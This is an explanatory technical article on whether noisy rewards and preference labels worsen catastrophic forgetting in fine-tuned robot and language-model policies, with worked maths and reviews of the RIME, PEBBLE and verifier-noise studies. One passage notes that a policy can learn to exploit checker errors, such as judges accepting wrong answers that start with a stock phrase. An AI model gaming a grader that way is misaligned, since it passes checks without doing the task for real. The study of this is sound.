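# How noisy feedback affects catastrophic forgetting in fine-tuned policies

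## What a pre-trained policy is and how fine-tuning can make it forget

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a neural network loses abilities it already had while training on something new. Research on it goes back to 1989 and mostly concerns networks that learn one task after another, but it also affects policies. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in a given situation. For example, it can determine how a robot moves its joints next or how a language model answers a prompt. Developers commonly pre-train a policy to give it a broad range of behaviour, then fine-tune it on a narrower task, often with rewards or people's preferences. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the loss of pre-trained behaviour during fine-tuning as a central failure mode, particularly when the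 new goal is narrow compared with what the policy could do before.

Rewards and preference labels also contain mistakes. Feedback noise is any difference between the reward or label used in training and the correct one. Whether this noise makes forgetting worse is an open question.

In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) first let a simulated walking robot move about for 20,000 steps with no task, rewarding it only for reaching unfamiliar positions. They then trained it to walk using preferences from a program, which compared pairs of short clips and marked the one with the better walking. The program reversed each label with a probability of 30%, called the flip rate. When training switched from free exploration to preferences, performance dropped markedly. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to the robot forgetting its pre-trained policy, a problem they consider more serious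 when labels are noisy. However, they measured performance by the robot's walking score and did not test separately whether it kept the varied movement it learned in pre-training.

A flip rate of 30% is plausible. When the same researchers asked five students with no robotics background to judge clips of a simulated robot learning backflips, nearly 40% of the students' labels disagreed with a reward function written by experts.

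### How feedback reaches the policy

A reward is a number that rates what the policy has just done. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. Preferences don't come with a reward, so training has to construct one.

The walking robot follows a procedure from Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*. During pre-training the reward for a state depends on its distance from similar states that the robot has already visited, which pushes the robot to spread out. After that, a teacher compares pairs of clips, and a reward model, a second network, learns to predict the teacher's choices. The prediction uses the Bradley-Terry formula. If $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the sums of the reward model's scores over two clips, the predicted probability that the teacher prefers clip 1 is

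$$P(1 \succ 0) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_0} + e^{R_1}}$$

If clip 1 scores 2 and clip 0 scores 1, the formula gives clip 1 a 73% chance of winning. Training raises the predicted probability of whichever clip is labeled the winner, so a reversed label lowers the better clip's score and raises the worse clip's score.

The reward model influences the robot's policy through a critic, often called a Q-function, which estimates the future reward of taking a given action in a given state. Each update moves the critic's estimate towards the reward model's score for the current step plus the critic's own discounted estimate for the next step. The policy then shifts probability towards actions with high estimates. Lee and colleagues repeatedly collect labels, retrain the reward model, use it to rescore all stored experience, and update the critic and policy. A wrong label therefore affects the policy only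 through the reward model and the critic.

For language models, the prompt is often treated as the situation and the whole answer as a single action. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check gives each answer a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong. The update depends on the advantage, which is the answer's score minus a baseline. It makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

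Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common method of this kind. It takes its baseline from other answers to the same prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. For answer $i$ in a group with rewards $r$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

In an illustrative calculation, if one of four answers is right, its advantage is about 1.73 and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. If the check also accepts one wrong answer by mistake, the two accepted answers get +1 each and the other two get −1 each, so a single error changes all four updates. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques for language-model reasoning, notes that GRPO has no critic. By inference, an account of forgetting that depends on a faulty critic cannot apply to GRPO unchanged.

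GRPO is also an on-policy method, meaning that it trains on answers sampled from the current policy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead trains the model to imitate given answers, which can come from any source. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that this difference affects forgetting because on-policy training uses only outputs that the policy already produces with some probability and moves the policy gradually from there.

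To say how far a policy has moved, researchers use the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a starting policy $\pi_0$ and a fine-tuned policy $\pi$ it is

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y) \ln \frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

where $y$ runs over the possible outputs. It is zero when the two policies are identical. A policy that moves from an even split between two answers to 90% and 10% has a divergence of about 0.51. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this distance, taken on the new task, predicts forgetting of old ones, though *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) treats it as an incomplete predictor.

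### Three meanings of forgetting

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forgetting is Everywhere* that forgetting has no agreed definition. In work on fine-tuned policies, the word covers at least three things: an initial drop in performance on the fine-tuning task, lasting damage to performance on that task, and loss of skill on other tasks.

In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) use "unlearning" for a fall in performance at the start of fine-tuning from which the policy may later recover, and "forgetting" for damage so severe that recovery becomes nearly impossible. In one experiment, they pre-trained policies on a fixed set of recorded data for a simulated kitchen task, then fine-tuned them on the same task without those data. With two training algorithms, CQL and IQL, success dropped to nearly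 zero and did not recover, which is forgetting by their definition. With CalQL, success also fell at first but then improved, which is unlearning without forgetting, though the policy struggled to pass its pre-trained level. They did not vary feedback noise.

In practice, telling a temporary drop from a permanent loss depends on how long the experiment lasts. A policy that has not recovered after 100,000 steps might recover after a million, so researchers who stop early cannot distinguish slow recovery from no recovery. Cheng and colleagues report that with their remedy, the walking robot's performance dropped less and recovered faster, which is evidence about an initial drop rather than permanent loss.

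Loss of skill on other tasks needs a different test. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a robot policy to pick up a can, then checked whether it could still open and close drawers. They also fine-tuned a language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on a series of tasks. They measured how far success on earlier tasks fell as the policies learned later ones, and how well the policies did on tasks they never practised in fine-tuning. With GRPO and a method that trains only a small addition to the frozen network, success on the earlier tasks fell by one percentage point or less in three benchmarks, while success on the unpractised tasks rose by 3 to 6 points. Neither group varied feedback noise.

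Some cases fall between these meanings. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) gives the example of a robot that can already pick up and place objects, but now has to open a drawer first. While practising on the drawer, it rapidly loses the ability to handle objects and then struggles to regain it. Wołczyk and colleagues count such a loss only to the extent that it hurts the combined task. The score for the whole task would show only slow learning, so a separate test of object handling would be needed to detect the lost skill.

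Even a separate test can mislead if it reports only an average. A language model that loses ten facts and gains ten others has the same score as before. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count the questions that the model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards. They then subtract the number of such changes that guessing would produce, because a model that guesses at random both times on questions with two options will appear to forget a quarter of them.

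Harmon and colleagues add that a model that answers wrongly may still have the knowledge. After further training on code, for instance, a model may answer a question about a US president and then continue with code, which makes its answer hard to extract.

### Forgetting and failure to learn

A policy can also do badly after fine-tuning because it never learned the new task. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measure learning and forgetting separately in *Retaining by Doing*. The gain is accuracy on the new task after training minus accuracy before. The drop is the average accuracy on other tasks before training minus the average after.

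Their experiments with SFT show why both are necessary. A learning rate of 0.0001 gave high accuracy on the new task, often with severe forgetting. A rate ten times smaller reduced the forgetting but did not reach the same accuracy, even with more passes through the data. Part of the smaller rate's advantage is that the model had learned less, which the drop alone would not show. On one of Hu and colleagues' robot benchmarks, plain fine-tuning and a well-known protective method, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, both showed almost no forgetting, but success on the new tasks rose by 24 points with plain fine-tuning and by 9 with the protective method.

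Cheng and colleagues kept the walker's labels at 500 and raised the flip rate from 10% to 20% and then 30%. The average walking return fell from 909 to 806 and then 493. This is good evidence that noise harms fine-tuning, but again we can't tell from the return alone whether the robot lost useful movement or merely learned to walk badly, because either would produce a low return.

The following table, with invented percentages, separates the two possibilities. Runs A and B start from the same policy as the clean run.

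| Training run | New task | Old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 20 | 80 |
| Clean feedback, step 500 | 40 | 78 |
| Clean feedback, step 1,000 | 70 | 75 |
| Noisy run A, step 1,000 | 40 | 78 |
| Noisy run B, step 1,000 | 70 | 55 |

In run A, noise slows learning and causes no extra forgetting. The old-task score is three points higher than in the clean run of the same length because the policy has changed less. In run B, the policy learns the new task as well as with clean feedback but loses 20 more points on the old tasks.

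### The comparison that would answer the question

None of the experiments above both varied the noise and tested old skills. Cheng and colleagues did only the first, and Chen, Shenfeld, Hu and their colleagues did only the second. A decisive experiment would fine-tune several copies of one pre-trained policy, some with correct feedback and others with the same feedback after reversing a known share of the labels. The algorithm, the tasks and the number of labels would stay the same. The number of labels matters because, at a flip rate of 30%, Cheng and colleagues raised the walker's average return from 493 to 741 just by doubling it.

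The experimenters would test every copy at regular intervals on the new task and on a fixed set of old skills. They would have to score the new task with the correct reward, since a noisy reward would give credit for mistakes. They would also have to keep testing well past the start of fine-tuning, or they could mistake an initial drop for lasting damage.

The old-task scores then need to be compared both at equal new-task performance and at equal training length. The first comparison shows how much old skill each policy lost for the same gain, and the second shows how much a developer with a fixed budget would lose. The results can differ. Suppose run A in the table continues to step 2,500, where it finally reaches 70% on the new task, and its old-task score has by then fallen to 62%. Noise had caused no extra forgetting at step 1,000, but at equal new-task performance it caused 13 points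 of extra forgetting, because the policy needed more training to reach 70%. Both results would be correct, but reporting only one could mislead readers.

Comparing one clean run with one noisy run would not be enough, because the learning rate also affects how much a policy forgets, and the best rate for clean feedback may not be the best for noisy feedback. Shenfeld and colleagues faced the same problem when comparing reinforcement learning with SFT, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted, for each method, the best old-task score achievable at each level of new-task performance. The same approach would work for comparing clean and noisy feedback. If the noise is so heavy that no setting reaches the clean run's final new-task score, the two curves can still show which policy forgets more over the range that both reach.

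## Kinds of wrong feedback and what each does to the expected update

In the simplest kind of feedback noise, each label is flipped independently with the same known probability, whatever behaviour it describes. Researchers often use this noise because a single number, the flip rate, describes it completely.

Automatic checkers can accept wrong answers (false positives) or reject right ones (false negatives), and they usually make one of these mistakes more often than the other. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write $\rho_0$ for the false positive rate and $\rho_1$ for the false negative rate. They compared two checkers on answers to 500 problems from a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. A language model acting as judge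 wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168.

Errors can also depend on the content of the output. In one of the 500 problems, the correct answer was 448/15625, and the rule-based checker rejected the equivalent decimal, 0.028672. In another, the judge accepted a response with an empty answer box. A policy can learn from these errors because it controls the format and wording that trigger them.

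Finally, a reward may have nothing to do with the output, as when a coin toss decides it. A flip rate of 50% turns any yes-or-no reward into a coin toss.

### Simulated teachers

Human labels are expensive, so researchers who study preference learning often replace the human with a program that knows the true reward and deliberately gives imperfect labels. Cheng and colleagues list four of these simulated teachers from B-Pref, a benchmark published in 2021: Mistake, Equal, Skip and Myopic.

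The Mistake teacher, which Cheng and colleagues used for their walking robot, reverses labels at a fixed rate. The Equal teacher labels two clips as equally good when their total rewards are close, so the reward model learns to give each clip a 50% chance of being preferred. The Skip teacher does not compare two clips when neither shows much of the desired behaviour. The Myopic teacher gives the end of a clip more weight than the beginning.

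Only the Mistake teacher flips labels independently. The Skip teacher gives no wrong labels, but it leaves the reward model with less information about poor behaviour, which is what an untrained policy mostly shows. The Myopic teacher's errors depend on what the clips contain. Suppose one clip earns rewards of 3, 3 and 0 over three steps and another earns 0, 1 and 4. The first is better, with a total reward of 6 compared with 5. A teacher that halves the weight for each step back in time scores them 2.25 and 4.5, so it prefers the second. Asking again doesn't help, because the teacher gives the same wrong answer every time.

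In the benchmark's tests, Mistake clearly harmed performance on many tasks, and reversing 10% of labels could reduce performance sharply. Those 2021 results measure performance on the fine-tuning task and don't show whether the policies forgot anything.

### The expected reward under random errors

Let $r$ be the correct reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward that the checker actually gives. A right answer receives a 1 with probability $1-\rho_1$ and a wrong answer receives a 1 with probability $\rho_0$. The expected noisy reward is therefore

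$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = r(1-\rho_1) + (1-r)\rho_0 = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,r$$

The term $\rho_0$ is the same for every answer, so it disappears when the algorithm subtracts a baseline. This leaves the correct reward multiplied by $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$, which is also the gap between the expected rewards of a right and a wrong answer. If each reward is flipped independently with probability 0.3, a right answer receives 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.3, so the gap falls from 1 to 0.4. The expected update still points in the correct direction but is 40% as large.

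The expected update points in the correct direction as long as $\rho_0+\rho_1$, the sum of the two error rates, is below 1. At exactly 1, correct and wrong answers receive the same average reward, so the expected update from the reward is zero. Above 1, training favours wrong answers.

The language-model judge came close to that point. Its 81 and 168 errors are counts out of all 500 answers, whereas $\rho_1$ is the error rate among right answers only and $\rho_0$ is the rate among wrong ones. The two rates therefore add up to at least 0.96 however many answers were right, which leaves a gap of at most 0.04.

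Wrong preference labels have a similar effect. If a reward model is trained on the same pair of clips many times and 30% of the labels are reversed, it learns to give the better clip a 70% chance of winning. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a score difference of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. With 10% of the labels reversed, the difference is about 2.2, and with none reversed, training would keep increasing it. At both error rates the better clip still scores higher, but by less than it would with perfect labels. The same targets apply to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

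In *CANDERE-COACH*, Li, Das and Taylor (2024) trained a simulated cart to balance a pole using a program that approved or disapproved of its actions. The program reversed some of its verdicts, each independently of the others, and the algorithm used each verdict directly as the advantage. With unlimited feedback, the cart still learned when 40% of the verdicts were wrong. They attribute this to the law of large numbers, since the errors average out as long as most of the feedback is correct. When they limited the feedback, more noise worsened performance or slowed learning. The policy started out random, so it had no pre-trained behaviour to forget.

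Averaging out the flips takes time, however. When 40% of the feedback is flipped, the gap between the correct and flipped shares is 0.2, so the expected update is a fifth of its clean size and the policy needs roughly five times as many updates to move as far. This estimate leaves out the extra scatter that noise adds to each update.

### The effect on distance from the starting policy

A smaller expected update suggests that a policy trained on noisy feedback might stay closer to where it started. One standard training objective makes this exact. It rewards the policy for good answers and charges it for moving away from its starting policy $\pi_0$:

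$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The KL divergence here runs in the opposite direction from the one defined earlier, because it averages over answers from the fine-tuned policy instead of the starting one. The best policy under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

so each answer keeps its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

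In a simple example, a prompt has one right answer and one wrong answer, the starting policy gives each equally often, and $\beta = 0.25$. With correct feedback, the right answer's factor is $e^4 \approx 54.6$ and the wrong answer's is 1, so the right answer's probability rises to 0.98. With 30% flips, the gap in expected reward is 0.4 and the ratio of the factors is $e^{1.6} \approx 4.95$, so the probability is 0.83. The table shows the same calculation at several flip rates, with the KL divergence in nats (natural-log units).

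| Flip rate | Expected reward, right / wrong | Final probability of the right answer | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 / 0.0 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 30% | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

In this ideal case, noise keeps the policy closer to its starting point. If that distance predicts forgetting, as Shenfeld and colleagues found, a policy should forget less when 30% of its feedback is flipped than when all of it is correct. It should also learn less, as with run A in the earlier table.

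The advantage disappears when the policies are compared at equal performance on the new task. Multiplying the reward gap by 0.4 has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 0.4, so 30% flips act like raising the penalty from 0.25 to 0.625. Cai and colleagues also note that the scaling factor can be interpreted as changing the trade-off between reward and KL. A developer who lowers $\beta$ to 0.1 recovers the clean result exactly, with a probability of 0.98 and a divergence of 0.60. In this calculation, independent flips therefore have no effect on old behaviour once the developer has compensated for them.

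The protection also depends on a substantial penalty. Cai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, and most of their experiments used a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%. In the two-answer example, the ratio of the factors would be $e^{1000}$ with clean rewards and $e^{700}$ with noisy ones, so the right answer's final probability is practically 1 either way. With a penalty this small, the length of training limits how far the policy moves much more than the penalty does.

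### Why GRPO does not restore the gap

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation does not undo the shrinkage, because noise shrinks only the expected rewards. Individual rewards are still 0 or 1, and their standard deviation depends on how many answers the checker accepts. The division would undo the shrinkage if noise multiplied every reward by 0.4, since that would also multiply the standard deviation by 0.4.

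Suppose a policy answers a prompt correctly 90% of the time, and groups are large enough for averages to be reliable. With correct feedback, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}=0.3$, so the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is $1/0.3$, or about 3.3. If 20% of the checker's verdicts are flipped, it accepts 74% of the answers, because $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$. The standard deviation rises to 0.44 and the reward gap falls from 1 to 0.6, so the advantage gap falls to about 1.4. This is a 59% reduction, compared with the 40% that the flips would cause without normalization.

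With normalization, the expected update also depends on which kind of error the checker makes. The three noisy checkers in the next table all have a total error rate of 0.4, so without normalization they would shrink the expected update equally. The entries are again calculated for large groups.

| Checker | Advantage gap at 10% accuracy | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
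| 20% flips | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 40% false negatives only | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 40% false positives only | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

False positives do more damage than false negatives until the policy gets most answers right, after which false negatives do more. A rule-based checker that rejects unusual formats would therefore do little damage at first and more as the policy improved. Any mix of errors shrinks the normalized gap, because that gap equals the clean gap multiplied by the correlation between the noisy and the correct rewards, which is below 1 whenever there are errors.

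### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, the formula for the expected reward can be solved for the correct one. Cai and colleagues call this the backward correction. It replaces each noisy reward with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

With $\rho_0=0.1$ and $\rho_1=0.2$, an accepted answer scores about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. Right answers then average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0, as they would with a perfect checker. The method's weakness is that dividing by $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$ magnifies the spread of the rewards when the total error rate, $\rho_0+\rho_1$, is close to 1.

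The paper's forward correction avoids the division and needs only the false-negative rate, $\rho_1$. It weights the update for each accepted answer by $\rho_1$ and for each rejected answer by $\rho_1-1$, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in the same example. The average weight is then 0 for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones. Right answers still become more likely, because the update lowers the probability of wrong answers and the probabilities must add up to 1.

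Neither correction would change anything in ordinary GRPO. Both only shift and rescale the noisy rewards, and GRPO's normalization removes any shift or rescaling. Cai and colleagues therefore leave out the division by the group's standard deviation and use the corrected values directly in the update.

In tests with artificial noise on six mathematics benchmarks, both corrections generally brought performance close to the level reached with clean rewards. For real noise, the researchers estimated the false-negative rate during training by sending a tenth of the rejected answers to a second checker. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the forward correction averaged 33.7% accuracy, compared with 31.6% when trained with the uncorrected rule-based checker. Using the second checker to overturn rejections, without the correction, gave 30.1%. These experiments measured performance on the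 fine-tuned task but did not measure forgetting.

### When errors depend on the content

These calculations all assume that the checker treats every right answer alike and every wrong answer alike. Otherwise, a wrong answer may have the highest expected reward. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language-model judges accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. Suppose a judge accepts 67% of wrong answers with that phrase and 60% of right answers without it. Training would then favour the wrong answers, and more feedback would make that preference more certain.

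Content-dependent errors can also remove behaviour that correct feedback would leave alone. In one experiment by Cai and colleagues, a simulated checker had a false-negative rate of 5% for standard answer formats and 45% for riskier ones, such as decimals. Right answers therefore earned 0.95 and 0.55 on average. A perfect checker would reward both equally and leave an even split between them unchanged. With $\beta=0.25$, the difference of 0.4 shifts an even split to 83% and 17%. This is the same shift that 30% flips produced between a right and a wrong answer, but here it moves the policy away from a valid way of answering. This suggests that noise of this kind can cause forgetting in a way that independent flips cannot, at least in expectation.

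The result of that experiment was worse than the calculation suggests. The checker also accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it always gave the same verdict on the same response. Ordinary training lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the six benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%, although both corrections assume that the error rates don't depend on the content. A right answer in a risky format still received an average reward of 0.55, compared with 0.20 for a wrong answer, so a reversed ranking of right and wrong can't explain the fall. The experiment did measure a loss of existing ability, but on the kind of task the model was being trained to do.

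Real errors produced a similar fall. When Cai and colleagues used a language-model judge as the only source of reward, the average accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct dropped from 12.6% to 8.7%, whereas the rule-based checker raised it to 15.9%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with the judge, from 25.2% to 29.6%, but reached 41.1% with the rule-based checker. Smaller updates in the correct direction could explain Qwen's weaker improvement, but not Llama's decline.

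Content-dependent errors can also be less harmful than random ones. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) returned to the task of balancing a pole on a cart, this time with a vision-language model as the teacher, choosing which of two images showed the pole closer to upright. The smallest model chose wrongly 45.8% of the time, yet the policy trained on its labels reached a return of −201, where values closer to zero are better. When the researchers instead reversed labels uniformly at random at the same rate, the return was −2,237 and the policy failed completely.

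Their explanation is that the model mostly confused images that looked alike. Mistaking a pole that leans slightly left for one that leans slightly right does the reward model little harm, and the labels on clearly different images were still accurate enough to teach it that a falling pole is bad. Uniform flips spread the errors evenly, so at a rate of 45.8% they leave a gap of only 0.084 between the probabilities of a correct and a wrong label on every pair, including the easy ones.

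The result doesn't hold at lower error rates. Policies trained with two larger vision-language models, which made errors 7.0% and 0.8% of the time, had returns of −158 and −46, while uniform flips at the same rates gave −22 and −23. The researchers trained only one policy with each larger model, so chance may account for some of the difference. In a harder task, moving a football into a goal with a robot arm, the policy failed under both kinds of noise.

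Li and colleagues also simulated content-dependent errors in three walking and running tasks, using the noise-filtering method of Cheng and colleagues. At an error rate of 10%, the final return was lower than with uniform flips in 20 of 24 comparisons. At 20%, it was lower in only 11 of 24. The effect depended heavily on which labels were wrong. A simulated running robot's return at a 40% error rate was 2 when the errors fell on the pairs hardest for the reward model to separate, compared with 309 under uniform flips. A walking robot's return was higher when the errors fell on clips with similar movements (360) than under uniform flips (120).

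Some of the harm comes from the filter, which discards or reverses labels that disagree strongly with the reward model's predictions. Errors on pairs that the reward model is unsure about rarely produce such strong disagreement. With PEBBLE, which does no filtering, the running robot's return was 188 with errors on the hardest pairs and 234 with uniform flips, a small difference given how much the runs varied. Li and colleagues measured only the return on each task, so their experiments show how the type of noise affects learning but not what the policies forgot.

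### A measurement of noise and forgetting together

Cai and colleagues tested old skills in one experiment. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics with clean rewards, noisy rewards, and noisy rewards with each correction, then tested it on four benchmarks outside mathematics. MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects, ARC-Challenge covers school science, HellaSwag tests common sense, and GPQA covers graduate-level science. The table gives accuracy in percent.

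| Training | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 73.9 | 55.0 | 28.4 |
| Clean rewards | 61.1 | 73.9 | 55.9 | 29.1 |
| Noisy rewards | 50.0 | 43.9 | 33.9 | 19.4 |
| Noisy, backward correction | 60.8 | 73.8 | 55.6 | 28.8 |
| Noisy, forward correction | 61.3 | 74.2 | 56.1 | 29.2 |

Clean rewards caused no measurable forgetting on these tests, while noisy rewards caused a great deal. This contradicts the ideal case's prediction and is direct evidence that noise can make forgetting worse. But the result comes from one model, without error bars, and the paper doesn't state the noise rates for this comparison. The corrected runs also left out GRPO's usual normalization, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of correcting the rewards from the benefit of dropping that step.

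It is also unclear how much knowledge the model lost. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, but the model trained on noisy rewards scored 19.4%. This suggests that some of its responses may no longer have contained an answer that could be scored, the problem Harmon and colleagues describe with models trained on code.

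## The argument that noisy preferences erase a policy through its critic

The language model that lost so much accuracy on unrelated benchmarks was trained with GRPO, which has no critic. The most explicit claim that noise worsens forgetting comes from robotics, where Cheng and colleagues attributed the effect to the critic in 2024. They made the claim in arguing for RIME, their method for learning from unreliable preferences. RIME modifies PEBBLE, the 2021 procedure used to train the walking robot described earlier, and the claim depends on what PEBBLE does with its critic when exploration ends.

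### How PEBBLE moves from exploration to preferences

Clips of a robot moving at random are hard to compare, because none shows much worth preferring. Lee and colleagues therefore let the robot explore first, so that the teacher's earliest labels would compare varied and coherent movements. During this phase the critic learns to estimate how much novelty an action will lead to, and the policy learns to seek it.

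When exploration ends, PEBBLE keeps the policy and the recorded experience but starts a new critic with random weights. This reset appears only in Lee and colleagues' pseudocode, where the exploration routine returns only the policy and the experience. The old critic estimates future novelty, which is a poor guide to walking, so discarding it makes some sense, but the new critic contains no information about walking either.

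Labeling begins after the exploratory phase. In tests with a 30% error rate, Cheng and colleagues gave their walking robot 100 labels every 20,000 steps, up to a total of 1,000. On average, 30 of the first 100 would be wrong. Three small networks learn from the labels and together form the reward model, which gives each step a score between −1 and 1. PEBBLE rescores all recorded experience, so a wrong label can change the reward for movements the robot made much earlier, including those from the exploratory phase.

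Lee and colleagues tested whether exploration was worth the time by training a simulated four-legged robot with and without it. With 1,400 labels from a program that made no mistakes, the robot learned faster and reached a higher return if it had explored first. Some benefit of pre-training therefore survives the critic's reset when the labels are correct, but the policy itself may not. Lee and colleagues credit the benefit to a better reward model, since varied clips make the labels more useful, and that benefit would remain even if the policy soon forgot how to explore.

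### From a wrong label to a lost policy

Cheng and colleagues' argument has four premises:

1. Wrong labels bias the reward model.
2. The critic learns from the reward model and inherits its bias.
3. The biased critic gives the policy a poor signal about which actions to take.
4. Following that signal, the policy loses the gains of pre-training.

They add that PEBBLE's reset of the critic makes the loss worse.

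They rely on *B-Pref* (2021), the benchmark of simulated teachers, for the bias in the reward model. It found that existing methods perform poorly when the teacher is irrational. In their own experiments, they report returns and success rates, but not how accurately the reward model ranks clips. The premise is still plausible, particularly when there are few labels. Independent flips shrink the expected difference in score between a better and a worse clip without reversing it, but chance can reverse it in a small sample. If only five labels bear on some distinction between movements and each has a 30% chance of being wrong, most of the five will be wrong about 16% of the time. With 25 labels, the figure falls below 2%.

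Results with more labels partly fit this explanation. With 30% of the labels wrong, doubling the number of labels from 500 to 1,000 raised the return of PEBBLE's walker from 230 to 431. In a task where a robot arm presses a button, doubling the number from 10,000 to 20,000 raised the success rate only from 17.8% to 22.0%, so too few labels can't be the only problem there.

Cheng and colleagues support the critic's inherited bias with a proof. Let $\delta$ be a limit on the reward model's average error over the states and actions that the policy encounters, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts. If $Q_{\hat r}$ is the correct critic for the learned reward and $Q_r$ the correct critic for the true one, then

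$$\mathbb{E}\,\left|Q_{\hat r} - Q_r\right| \le \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

Their experiments use $\gamma = 0.99$, so an average reward error of 0.1 allows a critic error of up to 10. The critic's scale also grows a hundredfold, since rewards between −1 and 1 add up to values between −100 and 100. The error is therefore at most 5% of the range in both cases.

The proof sets an upper limit on the critic's error but doesn't show that the error reaches it. A large error also may not mislead the policy. If the reward model added 0.5 to the score of every step, its predictions about two clips of equal length would not change, because both totals would rise equally. The critic's estimates would all be 50 too high, but they would rank the actions in the same order. A small error could still mislead the policy if it reversed the order of two actions with similar values. The proof also assumes that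 the critic has learned the reward model's scores perfectly, so it leaves out the errors of a new critic with random weights.

Cheng and colleagues infer that the critic misdirects the policy, without testing this by comparing the critic's ranking of actions with the ranking under the true reward. They cite Uchendu and colleagues (2023), who found that a learner with a randomly initialised critic quickly forgets a policy it has received from elsewhere. An untrained critic can do damage even when the rewards are correct, so that result doesn't show what wrong labels add.

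### The transition experiment

Two learning curves are the direct evidence for the lost gains. One shows the drop described earlier, after the walker's switch to preferences with 30% errors (Walker-walk), and the other shows a similar drop for a four-legged robot (Quadruped-walk). Both robots explored for 20,000 steps, compared with 9,000 in the main experiments on these tasks. RIME's warm start reduced the drop and sped up recovery.

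The exploratory phase did not reward walking, so the walking return is only an indirect measure of what the robots forgot. A robot that moves about energetically presumably earns some walking reward by accident, and the drop shows that it loses some of this. Cheng and colleagues could have tested for lost exploration by scoring the policies with the exploration reward throughout, but a falling score would have been hard to interpret because successful training would also lower it. A robot that walks steadily visits fewer unfamiliar positions than one that explores.

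A larger gap in the evidence is the lack of a control with correct labels. Cheng and colleagues claim that forgetting becomes more serious under noisy feedback, but their curves show only one error rate. The same transition without errors isn't described in the paper, its appendix, or the instructions published with the code for training with simulated and human teachers. This control would be easy to add for PEBBLE, because they ran PEBBLE with the code from *B-Pref*, where the probability of a mistake is a single setting with a default of zero.

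Without that control, one can't tell how much of the drop comes from noise. Some drop seems likely even with perfect labels, because the new critic starts with random estimates, the reward model has been trained on only 100 comparisons, and the goal has changed from novelty to walking. Only the additional drop at 30% errors would support the claim that noise makes forgetting worse.

Final scores with an error-free teacher suggest that the transition lowers PEBBLE's performance even without noise. RIME's walker reached an average return of 959 and PEBBLE's 877, with standard deviations of 3 and 44 across five runs. RIME uses a warm start and also filters out suspect labels, but an error-free teacher gives it no wrong labels to remove, so the warm start is the likelier cause of the difference. On the four-legged robot, the scores were 678 and 620, too close to separate given PEBBLE's standard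 deviation of 194.

### How the warm start works

The warm start uses the exploratory phase to train the reward model, which would otherwise begin preference learning with random weights. Each step of exploration already has a reward for novelty. RIME subtracts the average novelty reward, divides by three standard deviations, and clips the result to just inside the reward model's output range of −1 to 1. For example, if the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2, a novelty reward of 0.8 becomes 0.5. The reward model then learns to predict these values by minimising its squared error.

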